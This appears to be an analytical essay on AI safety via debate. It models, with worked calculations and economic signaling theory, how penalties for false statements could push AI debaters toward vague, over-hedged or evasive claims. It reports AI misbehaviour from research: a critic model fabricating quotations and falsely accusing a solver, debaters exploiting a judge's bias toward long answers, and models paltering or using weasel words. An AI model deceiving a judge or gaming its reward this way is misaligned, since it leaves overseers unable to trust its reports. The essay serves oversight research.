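# How heavy lie penalties can push AI debaters toward vague and over-hedged claims

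## Debate, lie penalties and the forms evasion takes

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check. Two AI debaters argue in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea.

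In the basic game, both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska, the other says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge only has to settle the point where they end up, and nobody has to list every fact about Alaska and Bali.

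Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

But an opponent can only refute a lie that has some definite content. The one experiment in the 2018 paper suggests that this matters. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The liar did better when it didn't have to name its false digit in advance. Without that requirement, the honest program's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. The game involves no language, so it can't show anything about vague wording.

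The evidence on debate in general is mixed, though better than it was. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and stayed there. The choice of judge seems to matter a good deal. In one set-up of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although that drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The critic's skill matters too, since in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026),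 debate without training helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer would still have to establish before relying on debate, including that training reaches the honest equilibrium.

### Two ways to make a lie expensive

The simplest approach is to leave the punishment to the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has exposed it, even if the ruling leaves the original question unanswered. An OpenAI team that ran debates between people in late 2019 made this a firm rule by telling judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. Under that assumption, a debater loses if there is compelling evidence that they lied, and the judge can accept as true anything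 both debaters agree on. The rule is attractive because spotting one lie is much easier than weighing two whole cases.

The team acknowledged that the assumption will sometimes be false. They defended it by arguing that honest play only has to beat each dishonest strategy, which doesn't depend on what the judge does when both debaters lie. They left open how the assumption affects training, when both debaters may well be lying.

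Even a rule that the first debater caught in a falsehood loses gives debaters a reason to limit what they claim. Suppose the question is the sum of a list of numbers too long for the judge to add up. A debater who gives a subtotal for each half of the list, so that the judge can follow, offers the opponent two more figures to attack than a debater who states only the total. The standard reply is that the judge should favour whoever offers support that can be checked, which works if judges reliably do so.

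In the strict sense, a lie penalty is a deduction from the debater's reward that applies whatever the judge decides. After the debate, a checker (an expert, a stronger model, or a program that runs a test) examines some of the debater's statements, and the training process deducts a fixed amount L for each one found false. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a debater with n statements found false receives 1 − nL for winning and −nL for losing. With L at 0.1, a debater that wins but is caught in one lie keeps nine-tenths of the reward. With L at 5, one statement found false cancels the reward from five wins. A statement with probability q of being found false carries an expected penalty of qL, and the debater can lower q, though not L, by changing how it words the statement.

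The best argument for adding lie penalties to the verdict comes from the courts, which Irving and colleagues consider a useful analogy for debate. Courts do not rely on verdicts alone to keep people honest. A lying witness risks prosecution for perjury, and a lawyer who misleads a judge risks professional discipline and a bad reputation in later cases. An AI debater faces no such consequences unless the protocol adds them. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game and argue that memory of past debates would not change the best strategy, so a reputation for lying does a debater no harm. Courts also screen what the jury hears. The forum post *parallels between ai safety by debate and evidence law* suggests that a mediator could do the same for debates, removing arguments of a kind known to mislead before the judge sees them. However, this screening would not penalize a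 debater for trying to get such an argument through.

Telling debaters to be honest does not seem to be enough. Kenton and colleagues prompted their critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, but still rewarded it for beating the solver. By the end of training, it behaved just like a critic given an openly adversarial prompt. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began fabricating quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A program could catch an invented quotation with a text search, so a penalty for it would be easy to apply.

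Some people who work on debate would not want a lie penalty. In the team's blog post about the same experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. They write that the protocol is still working correctly if the critic lies, because only the solver's first answer matters after training. However, they list the critic's bluster among the main limitations of the work.

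*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* raises a different problem with lie penalties in zero-sum debate. If the first debater has already given the best answer, the second has to defend a worse one, so an outside penalty for lying would punish it for playing its role and could stall training. The essay proposes scoring each statement instead: +1 for a convincing rebuttal, 0 for conceding or failing to convince, and −2 for the debater whose statement the opponent has just rebutted. A rebuttal is then worth attempting only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be rebutted itself. If the penalty were 10 instead of 2, it would have to be more than ten times as likely, and a debater with a good but not overwhelming argument should keep quiet. The essay also notes that under its own scheme, a debater who doubts its opponent's honesty could reasonably resign as early as possible. Its author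 later withdrew much of the case for abandoning zero-sum scoring, but the calculation of when to keep quiet does not depend on that case.

The name "lie penalty" is also a little inaccurate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that lying requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, but a checker can usually tell only whether the statement is false. An honest debater that is 90% sure of a claim therefore has a one-in-ten chance of being penalized if the claim is checked, so it too has reason to word its claims carefully.

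### Five forms of evasion

Take a debate over whether a piece of code has a security flaw. The code runs the login page of a website, and the judge is a manager who cannot read it. There is in fact a flaw: the program pastes whatever a visitor types in the name box straight into a database command, so a visitor who types the right fragment of a command can read every customer's record. The debater arguing for the flaw could make a precise claim, such as "Line 42 passes the name box to the database unaltered, and typing a single quotation mark there will produce a database error." Anyone with a test copy of the site could check that in a minute. If the claim is wrong in any detail, the debater pays. These are the alternatives:

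| Form | What the debater offers instead | Why a checker cannot mark it false |
|---|---|---|
| Vague claim | "The login page does not handle input safely." | "Safely" could refer to stolen records or merely to a missing limit on the length of names |
| Over-hedged claim | "Line 42 may be a problem in some cases", from a debater that has run the test and is nearly certain | It survives even if line 42 turns out to be sound |
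| Unfalsifiable claim | "A sufficiently determined attacker would get in." | If an attack fails, the attacker was not determined enough |
| Empty claim | "Code that accepts input from strangers deserves careful review." | It is true of every login page ever written |
| Non-answer | Asked whether the name box reaches the database unaltered, the debater talks about who maintains the code | It contains no answer to check |

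Some of these five claims leave the judge worse off than others. The over-hedged claim identifies line 42, so the manager knows where to send an engineer, but not how urgently. The empty claim gives the manager no information. The vague claim is probably the most dangerous, because the manager may hear the alarming reading while the debater can still fall back on the harmless one. Cross-examination is mainly a response to this tactic. It lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since the copy was saved. The debater on the other side can use the same kinds of evasion, for example by making the equally vague claim that "the code follows standard practice".

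Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked for four habits in the output of language models. Two of them, "weasel words" and "empty rhetoric", correspond closely to over-hedged and empty claims. A third, paltering, means using true statements to mislead, as when a seller mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its risks. A lie penalty would miss that too, since each statement is true. The fourth, the unverified claim, is a confident assertion without support, which is close to the opposite of evasion, and a lie penalty might well discourage it. When training rewarded small Llama models for satisfying users, all four habits became more common in a simulated shopping task, with weasel words rising by 26.8% and paltering by 57.8%. That training included no lie penalty, so the result shows that rewards can shift these habits but doesn't show that penalties would.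 After training, paltering hurt users' decisions the most and weasel words had no significant effect on them, so over-hedging may not be the most harmful of these habits.

Most research on non-answers is about politicians. A 2026 contest for programs that detect evasion used questions and answers from White House interviews. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) lists its labels, which include dodging, deflection, declining to answer, claiming ignorance and answering too generally. People find these hard to tell apart. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports agreement among human annotators of 0.64 on whether an answer was clear, ambivalent or a refusal, and 0.48 on the nine finer labels. The five forms above are probably about as hard to tell apart.

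### The honest hedge

Now suppose the debater cannot see the database library's source, and some versions of the library neutralise dangerous input on their own. It writes, "I am about 70% confident that this is exploitable. It depends on the library version, which I cannot see." This hedge is not an evasion, because the number matches what the debater believes and the manager learns that the library version is the next thing to check.

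Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, provided it can also argue successfully that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could plead ignorance on every question and the method would be useless. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They also concede that supervisors would notice debaters pleading ignorance all the time but might not notice a debater that fails to admit ignorance when it should.

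A judge cannot tell an honest hedge from an over-hedged claim by reading the sentence, because "line 42 may be a problem" is honest from a debater in real doubt and evasive from one that has run the test. The judge also needs some evidence of what the debater believes. Liang and colleagues offer a partial method, which estimates a model's belief from the probability it gives to an answer on a multiple-choice question, then measures how closely the model's flat assertions match those beliefs. Their index handles only claims of "true" or "false", so it would need reworking to grade hedged claims.

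### An inference from incentives

The worry that heavy lie penalties would push debaters towards these five forms is mostly an inference from incentives. If false statements carry a larger penalty and uncheckable ones carry none, a debater trained to maximise its reward should learn to make more uncheckable statements. No published debate experiment appears to have tested this by varying the size of a lie penalty.

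The debate training at Google DeepMind comes closest, since Kenton and colleagues imposed deductions separate from the verdict, but for bad formatting and excess length rather than falsehood. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's output grew much longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words, backed by a deduction for running over, restored the balance. The limits also had an unintended drawback, because the critic could not always explain a subtle error in so few words clearly enough to help the judge.

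## When a vague claim pays better than a precise one

A short calculation makes the inference from incentives exact and shows roughly how large a lie penalty must be before honest debaters, as well as liars, become vague.

In the login page example, the debater arguing that the page has a flaw can name line 42 and predict a database error, or it can write that the page "does not handle input safely". A win is again worth 1 and a loss 0. The precise claim adds *a* to the debater's expected reward from the verdict, and the vague claim adds *b*. Usually *a* is larger, because the manager can act on a line number. If *a* is 0.30 and *b* is 0.10, the precise claim raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the vague claim raises it by 10.

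Only the precise claim can cost the debater the penalty L. The risk depends on three more numbers:

- p is the debater's confidence that the precise claim is true.
- c is the chance that the checker penalises the claim if it is false. It is below 1 because the checker looks at only some statements and misses some errors.
- e is the chance that the checker penalises the claim by mistake if it is true. The test copy of the site might run a newer version of the database library, for instance, so that the predicted error never appears.

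The claim is false with probability 1 − p and true with probability p, so the overall chance of a penalty, the debater's exposure, is

x = (1 − p)c + pe

The precise claim is then worth a − xL on average, and the vague one is worth b. Precision pays only if

L < (a − b) / x

With c at 0.5 and e at 0.02, the limits are as follows.

| Debater's confidence in the precise claim | Exposure x | Largest L at which precision pays |
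|---|---|---|
| 0% (it knows the claim is false) | 0.500 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.260 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.068 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 0.025 | 8.1 |
| 100% | 0.020 | 10 |

### The useful range of penalties

If L is below 0.4, a debater who knows that line 42 is sound will still accuse it, because they stand to gain more from the lie than they risk losing. Between 0.4 and 2.9, the penalty separates liars from honest debaters: the liar does better with the vague complaint, while an honest debater who is 90% confident still does better by naming the line. Above 2.9, both give the judge the same vague, uninformative complaint. At 10, even a debater who is 99% confident turns vague, and one who is completely certain gains nothing by being precise.

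Even within the useful range, the penalty doesn't make a debater honest when it has to defend the wrong side. The debater still has to say something, and the penalty only changes which kind of bad statement it makes.

The same inequality gives the lowest confidence at which a debater will speak precisely. In the example it is about 63% when L is 1, 83% when L is 2 and 96% when L is 5. (Language models trained with penalties for wrong answers face a similar cut-off when they decide whether to answer at all.)

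The upper end of the useful range divided by its lower end is c/x, which depends on the checker's accuracy and the honest debater's confidence but not on the stakes a and b. For the debater who is 90% confident, the upper end is about seven times the lower. With a checker that never penalised a true claim, it would be ten times, the most any checker could achieve. At 60% confidence, the maximum is two and a half times, and with the example's checker the range runs only from 0.4 to 0.94. This is a problem because people want debate for hard questions, on which an honest debater will often be unsure.

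For very confident debaters, the checker's mistakes matter more than their own. At 99% confidence, about four-fifths of the exposure comes from e. If the checker wrongly penalised 5% of true claims instead of 2%, this debater would turn vague at a penalty of 3.7 rather than 8.1. If the checker made no such mistakes, the limit would rise to 40. Catching more lies lowers the penalty needed, but makes the useful range only slightly wider in proportion. With c at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the range for the 90% debater runs from about 0.2 to 1.9.

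Real debaters also have more than two wordings to choose from. "Line 42 is exploitable" can become "line 42 is probably exploitable", then "line 42 may be exploitable in some configurations". Each step makes the claim less persuasive but also less likely to be penalised. A debater that maximises its expected reward will never respond to a higher L by choosing a wording more likely to be penalised. So over-hedging may increase gradually as L rises, well before the debater abandons the claim altogether.

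The calculation assumes that a and b are the same for every debater, which is unlikely. A competent opponent will often rebut a false precise claim, so a should be lower for the liar. If it were 0.15, a penalty of only 0.1 would deter the lie, and if it were below 0.10, the liar would choose a vague claim even with no penalty. But a liar can also pick the most plausible falsehood, while an honest debater has to use the facts. If that raised the liar's a to 0.40, the penalty would have to exceed 0.6 to deter the lie. The numbers in the example are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured a, b, c or e in a real debate.

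### What an opponent changes

The analysis so far would also fit a lone witness in front of a judge. Adding an opponent changes most of the terms. The opponent can direct the checker to the statements most likely to be false, which raises c. It can also attack the vague claim by pointing out to the manager that the claim has a harmless reading.

Suppose that attack lowers b from 0.10 to zero. The gap between a and b grows from 0.20 to 0.30, and every limit in the table rises by half. The debater who is 90% confident now tolerates penalties up to 4.4 instead of 2.9. The liar's limit also rises, from 0.4 to 0.6, because the vague claim is now a less attractive alternative to lying. An opponent who is good at exposing vagueness therefore makes heavy penalties safer and light ones less effective. An evasion charge set by the rules would also lower b, without depending on the opponent's arguments.

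The opponent's success also depends on what it must do under the protocol. Buhl and colleagues point out that in classic debate, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the other's argument loses. They worry that a dishonest debater could force a draw with an obfuscated argument, one so tangled that an honest opponent cannot locate the error. A vague claim could have a similar effect with much less work. They have in mind a different protocol, in which one debater breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. That opponent could give a vague claim a low probability without refuting it, although the protocol was designed to address obfuscation, not vagueness.

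It also matters whether the points a debater loses to a penalty go to its opponent. Many arguments for debate rely on its zero-sum structure, which is part of the formal definition in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). If the opponent doesn't receive the points, the game is no longer zero-sum. Two vague debaters still share one win, just as two precise ones do, but they incur no penalties, so as a pair they do better by keeping the judge uninformed.

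Giving the penalty to the opponent restores the zero-sum structure, but it also rewards accusations. If L is 5 and e is 0.02, challenging a true statement as a lie gains the accuser 0.10 on average, as much as the vague claim was worth. If a failed accusation carries no penalty, the accuser should challenge every precise statement. The checker would then examine far more true claims and would probably penalise more of them by mistake, which raises e and pushes honest debaters towards vagueness.

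The obvious fix is to penalise failed accusations. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a protocol of this kind that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2024. One debater defends a claim about the outcome of a long computation, some steps of which may represent human judgements. At each step it must state a probability, which the opponent can accept or stop the debate to dispute. If the opponent disputes it, the verifier estimates the probability from repeated samples, and whichever debater was wrong loses the whole debate. An opponent that would otherwise have an even chance of winning should therefore stop the debate only if it is more than 50% sure that the stated probability is wrong.

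This protocol also prevents vague answers by requiring the debater to give a number. It is far from practical, since the formula for a single dispute can call for millions of samples. The verifier also accepts any estimate within a small tolerance, so a debater can still shade its numbers slightly without hurting its chances. Holland and colleagues show that such shading can reveal information to the judge about some unrelated matter, and that the amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

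### A speaker who knows the truth

Economists study a similar problem as a game between a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who must act on the sender's report. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) provides the basic model. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, such as the quality of a product, and wants the receiver to believe it is higher than it is. The sender claims a number and incurs a penalty that grows at an increasing rate with the distance between the claim and the truth. A factor k scales the penalty. One of Kartik's examples is a system of random audits with penalties for misreporting, which is close to a debate with a checker.

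In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so a seller who truthfully reported a quality of 0.6 would seem to be offering something worse. The seller is penalized for exaggerating, but the receiver can usually infer the truth. The exception is at the top of the scale, where senders run out of higher numbers to claim, so they all claim the maximum and the receiver cannot tell them apart.

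Heavier penalties for lying help a lot in this model. In the paper's worked example, at most 37% of senders can reveal their exact quality when k equals the size of the conflict of interest. That limit rises to 90% when k is ten times as large and 99% when it is a hundred times as large. As k grows without limit, every claim approaches the truth.

This result is consistent with the inequality, in which large penalties do harm, because Kartik's sender knows the truth exactly and is never penalized for reporting it. In the inequality's terms, p is 1 and e is 0, so exposure is zero and no penalty is too large. A debater who is 90% confident and faces a checker who sometimes makes mistakes has no such risk-free statement to make.

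Kartik also considers senders who can stay silent or make vague statements, such as "the quality is between 0.1 and 0.3". In a version the paper treats as natural, a vague statement counts as a lie only to the extent that its most favourable reading is false. Vague claims in debate benefit from the same leniency. If the receiver assumes the worst number in the stated range, nobody gains from being vague, and the earlier equilibria survive at every level of lying cost. But there is also an equilibrium in which every sender stays silent and the receiver acts on its prior beliefs. Economists have standard grounds for dismissing this equilibrium as implausible, but training might not reliably rule it out.

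Some experimental evidence supports the model. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let people communicate through free messages, by conspicuously wasting money, or both, and found that a model with Kartik's lying costs fitted their behaviour best. People may dislike lying even when nobody fines them for it, but a debater trained only to win may have no such reluctance, so the lie penalty might have to provide all the deterrence.

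Vagueness can also help the receiver. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, studies senders who care mainly about what the receiver does and only slightly about honesty. With several possible states of the world, a dislike of lying sustains informative communication only in simple cases, such as when only one of the messages is ever a lie. Communication stays informative in many more cases if senders are allowed to be vague. A rule that eliminated every vague statement could therefore deprive the judge of some information.

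### Separate costs for lying and deceiving

A debater can say something false without misleading anyone, and can mislead with a true statement. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, model separate penalties for saying something false and for misleading. Their sender wants the receiver to form a high estimate but has to report in a language that describes the facts imperfectly. Their example is a job applicant whose grades and past jobs are only a rough guide to ability.

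Suppose the checker marks claims about the severity of the login page flaw against a standard chart. The chart lists this kind of flaw as "medium", but on this site it would expose every customer's record. Calling it "critical" would help the manager understand the danger, but the checker would mark that claim false. The checker would accept "medium", even though that rating would leave the manager less worried than they should be.

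The sender's payoff in the model is

P − (ℓ/2)(r − s − n)² − (d/2)(P − m)²

Here r is the report and P is the receiver's estimate after reading it. The sender has observed s, and its best estimate is m. The literally correct report is s + n, so n is the gap between that report and what the sender observed. The weight ℓ sets the penalty for lying, which grows as the report moves away from s + n. The weight d sets the penalty for deceiving, which grows as the receiver's estimate moves away from the sender's.

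A sender who cares about deception will try to correct for the language, as a debater would by writing "critical". The lying penalty discourages that correction. As ℓ rises, the sender exaggerates less but passes on more of the gap n, and the receiver is less well informed. A higher d has the opposite effects.

To see how large the trade can be under the model's equations, suppose the facts, the sender's observation error and the language gap each have a variance of 1, the average gap is zero, and d is 1.

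| Lying cost ℓ | Average exaggeration | Share of the language gap passed on | Receiver's remaining uncertainty (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 35% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 89% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 99% | 0.66 |

The receiver starts with an uncertainty of 1 and could reduce it to 0.50 by learning everything the sender knows. Exaggeration almost vanishes as the lie penalty ℓ rises, but this helps the receiver little, because they already expected the exaggeration and subtracted it. They can't subtract the language gap, because it varies from case to case and they never see it. Still, the remaining uncertainty never exceeds 0.67 in this example, however high ℓ goes.

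At the other extreme, as ℓ shrinks towards zero, the receiver learns almost everything, but the exaggeration and the sender's costs grow without bound. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking this limit literally. To reveal nearly everything while keeping the sender's costs bearable, they favour a high cost of deception combined with some tolerance for lying. An extra penalty on statements that are both untrue and misleading can reduce the sender's costs further, almost to nothing in the limit.

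The added noise in this model arises because the sender sticks to the literal meaning of an imperfect language. The sender always reports an exact number and can be neither vague nor silent, so the result doesn't prove that heavy lie penalties make debaters vague. It shows a different way for a penalty to make a true statement less useful, which could happen even in a debate where nobody evades anything.

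The result also depends on the sender having some reason not to deceive. When d is zero, the sender passes on the whole language gap whatever the lying penalty, so raising ℓ reduces exaggeration without adding noise. This case may describe a debater better, because training rewards it for winning, and a debater on the wrong side wins by misleading the judge. A developer could add a penalty for deception, but someone would have to know the right answer. In an extension of the model where the enforcer sees only the report and what the language prescribed, not the facts the sender observed, the penalty for deception has no effect. Such a penalty might work on training questions with known answers, but not on the questions for which people want debate.

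In another extension, the receiver does not know how strongly the sender wants a high estimate. Raising the penalty for lying then informs the receiver when the penalty is low but harms the receiver when it is already high. This resembles the useful range in the inequality, but here a modest penalty helps because it limits exaggeration that the receiver cannot predict. A debate judge knows that each side wants to win, so this benefit would probably be smaller in a debate.

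### Two speakers who want opposite verdicts

These models differ from a debate mainly in having only one sender. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) comes closer. It has two senders who know the same facts, want opposite decisions and report to someone who must choose between two options. Each sender incurs a penalty for its own misreporting whatever the decision, as debaters do under a lie penalty.

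Even when senders compete, misreporting occurs in every equilibrium as long as the penalty for it is finite. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, each sender mixes truthful reports with exaggerated ones, and tells the truth more often as one option becomes clearly better. When the two options are equal, neither sender tells the truth, although the decision maker then loses nothing by choosing either one.

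A heavier lying cost still helps. In the paper's symmetric case, payoffs are linear and lying costs grow with the square of the misreport. Suppose each sender would abandon its preferred option only if the other were better by 1, and the first sender's option is better by 0.2. The formulas then imply that the second sender, who prefers the worse option, tells the truth about 80% of the time. Doubling the weight on the lying cost raises that to 91%, and whenever this sender tells the truth, the decision maker learns the exact facts.

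But Vaccari's senders must report an exact number, cannot withhold anything, and always know the facts. They are also never penalized for a true report. The model therefore suggests that heavy penalties would work well in a debate where vagueness was impossible and both debaters were certain of the facts. It cannot be used to test whether heavy penalties push debaters into vagueness, because its senders cannot make vague reports.

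*Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* is closer to the honest debater's problem. It models parties who try to influence a decision that affects them by choosing which facts to disclose, when disclosure is costly. Competition limits how far they can manipulate the decision maker, but typically they never reveal everything. A checker that sometimes penalises true claims has a similar effect, because each precise, true statement loses the debater eL on average. With e at 0.02 and L at 5, an honest debater would leave out any fact that added less than 0.10 to its chance of winning, even if it were certain of the fact. One remedy in the paper is for the decision maker to bar one of the parties from reporting, but in a debate that would remove the opponent who is supposed to catch the lies.

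## What the judge loses, and what a sceptical judge can recover

When an honest debater leaves out a true fact, the judge has to decide without it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the omission can matter.

Suppose the manager in the login page example initially thinks the debater warning of a flaw is equally likely to be right or wrong. The manager knows from past debates that 80% of debaters on the right side make a precise claim, compared with 20% of those on the wrong side. In 200 such debates, with the debater right in half of them, the manager would hear 80 precise claims from debaters who were right and 20 from debaters who were wrong. A precise claim should therefore raise the manager's confidence that the debater is right from 50% to 80%.

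How a vague claim should affect the manager depends on which side makes such claims more often. If both sides make them equally often, the manager's confidence that the speaker is right stays at 50%. In this example, though, every debater who isn't precise is vague, so 20 of the vague claims come from the right side and 80 from the wrong side. Hearing one should lower the manager's confidence to 20%. A manager who knows this pattern loses nothing from this kind of vagueness, and will be right in 80% of debates by believing the precise claims and disbelieving the vague ones.

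Vagueness hurts the judge when honest debaters turn vague too, because a vague claim is then no longer a warning sign. The figures in the table are invented, but they follow the pattern one would expect as a lie penalty rises.

| Lie penalty | Right-side debaters who are precise | Wrong-side debaters who are precise | Manager's belief after a precise claim | Manager's belief after a vague claim | Debates the manager gets right |
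|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Moderate | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% | 87.5% |
| Heavy | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% | 67.5% |
| Very heavy | 5% | 0% | 100% | 49% | 52.5% |

The last column equals 50% plus half the gap between how often the two sides make precise claims. The same formula holds if the manager hears both debaters instead of one, as long as each chooses its wording independently. So raising the penalty helps only while it reduces precise claims from the wrong side more than from the right side.

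Under the very heavy penalty, every precise claim comes from a debater on the right side. A developer who tracked only the share of statements found false would think the protocol was working better than ever, even though the manager's decisions were only slightly better than chance.

These figures also assume that the manager knows how often each side is vague. Suppose the manager instead treats every vague claim as no evidence either way. Under the light penalty, half of all claims are vague, and the manager would have to guess on each of them. Their success rate would fall from 80% to 65%, even though the debaters had said the same things.

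### The disclosure argument

The strongest reply to the worry about vagueness comes from economics. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that if speakers cannot lie and listeners assume the worst about anything left unsaid, speakers will end up revealing everything. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) explains the argument with a speaker who knows a number from 0 to 5 and wants the listener to guess as high as possible.

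Let the number be the severity of the login page flaw. The debater arguing for the flaw can prove the exact score, give a range that contains it, or say nothing. It can't state a false score, perhaps because the lie penalty is enormous. If it can only give the exact score or stay silent, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A debater with a 5 proves it, because silence would leave the manager with a lower estimate.
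2. The manager now knows that a silent debater has at most a 4. A debater with a 4 doesn't want the manager to lump it in with the lower scores, so it proves the 4.
3. The same reasoning applies to a 3, then a 2, then a 1. Only a debater with a 0 has no reason to speak, and the manager reads silence as 0.

Allowing ranges doesn't change the outcome. A sceptical manager reads "between 2 and 5" as a 2. A debater with a 4 would lose two points by saying it, so only a debater with a 2 can say it without loss, and the manager's reading turns out to be correct. Deversi and colleagues give the example of a college that ranks tenth and calls itself a "top 10 college". A sceptical applicant would assume it was tenth.

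If this argument applied to debate, heavy lie penalties would be harmless. They would even help, because the argument only works when nobody lies.

Milgrom and John Roberts added a second defence in their 1986 article *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, which showed that competition between speakers can make up for a listener who isn't suspicious enough. If the manager assumes the worst about a vague warning and the truth is harmless, the opposing debater gains by proving it. The first debater has the same incentive to prove the truth when it is alarming and the manager ignores the warning. The manager reaches the right answer as long as someone always has both the motive and the means to correct a mistake. Debate seems well suited to this, since it is designed so that the two debaters want opposite verdicts.

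Taken together, these arguments depend on the following conditions:

- Speakers cannot lie, or never find it worthwhile.
- The speaker knows the relevant fact, and the judge knows that the speaker knows it.
- The speaker can prove the fact without cost or risk.
- The judge knows which way the speaker wants to push them, so that "the worst" has a clear meaning.
- The judge knows what a vague statement could mean.
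- The judge really does assume the worst, or an opponent can prove what the speaker left out.

A debate protocol can meet some of these easily. It assigns each debater a side, so the judge always knows which conclusion each one is arguing for, and a heavy penalty should make outright lies rare. It is harder for the judge to know what a vague statement could mean. In the economists' models, a vague statement is a range such as "2 to 5", and everybody knows which numbers are in it. A manager who reads that the login page "does not handle input safely" may not know that this could refer to a missing limit on the length of names. The manager can't assume the worst reading without having heard of it, so the opponent has to point it out. Requiring exact statements also causes problems when the approved vocabulary fits the facts badly, as in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model of lying and deception.

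### An honest debater who isn't sure

The condition about knowledge fails when a debater is uncertain. The debater who can't see the library version is only 70% confident, so it has no fact to prove. It risks the penalty if it makes a flat claim, but if it says less, the judge can't tell it apart from a debater hiding a bad answer.

A small change to the severity example shows how this affects the disclosure argument. Suppose half of the debaters haven't been able to establish how severe their flaws are, and the manager can't tell which ones. Those flaws have an average severity of 2.5. If the only other silent debaters were those with a 0, the manager's best estimate for a silent debater would be about 2.1. A debater with proof of a 1 would then prefer to stay silent too. The estimate then falls to 2 and stays there, because a debater with a 2 gains nothing by staying silent.

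The chain of reasoning stops there, and debaters with a 0 or a 1 can hide among the honest ones who don't know. A manager who treated silence as a 0 would expose the hiders but would also underrate the honest debaters by 2.5 points on average. Deversi and colleagues raise a similar concern at the end of their paper, that an organisation may be vague because it is unsure of the facts, and that forcing it to be exact would give its readers more confidence than the evidence justifies.

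Competition doesn't solve this problem either, because if neither debater can see the library version, neither can prove anything about it, however strong the incentive.

Scepticism reduces what debaters gain from vagueness. In the Bayesian example, a precise claim raises the judge's belief in the debater's side by 30 percentage points, and a vague claim lowers it by 30. If the chance of winning changes by the same amounts, *a* is 0.30 and *b* is −0.30. With the same checker as before, a debater who is 90% confident then stays precise up to a penalty of 8.8, compared with 2.9 when *b* was 0.10.

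A debater that is only 60% confident turns vague when the penalty reaches 2.8. At a penalty of 5, it loses 0.76 on average by being precise and 0.30 by being vague, so it chooses to be vague, and the manager treats it as a probable liar. It would do better to hedge honestly by stating its confidence as a number, but only if the manager gave it credit for that.

The manager's scepticism also has to match experience to last. Suppose heavy penalties have already made most honest debaters vague. A manager who keeps track will notice that vague claims are no longer a sign of the wrong side, and will stop counting them against anybody. That brings *b* back to zero, and the limit for the 90% debater falls to 4.4. At penalties between 4.4 and 8.8, honest debaters could therefore settle into either precision or vagueness under the same rules, depending on which the judge expects. During training,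 the result might depend on how the debaters behaved when the penalty was introduced.

A developer could try to avoid the second habit by writing the sceptical reading into the rules, much as some legal procedures treat silence as a concession. But that rule would still penalise an honest debater who doesn't know the answer.

### How sceptical people are in practice

Deversi and colleagues tested the disclosure argument on 158 people in a Munich laboratory in 2017. Half were senders and half receivers, and they played 15 rounds with changing partners. In each round, the sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and chose what to tell the receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In one version, the sender could reveal the exact number or stay silent. In the other, the sender could also give any range that contained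 the number.

The software didn't allow false messages, so the experiment resembles a debate with a perfectly effective lie penalty. Senders quickly learned to mislead with true statements. Those with a 3 most often sent "3 to 5", and those with a 4 most often sent "4 to 5". Senders with a 1 mostly stayed silent.

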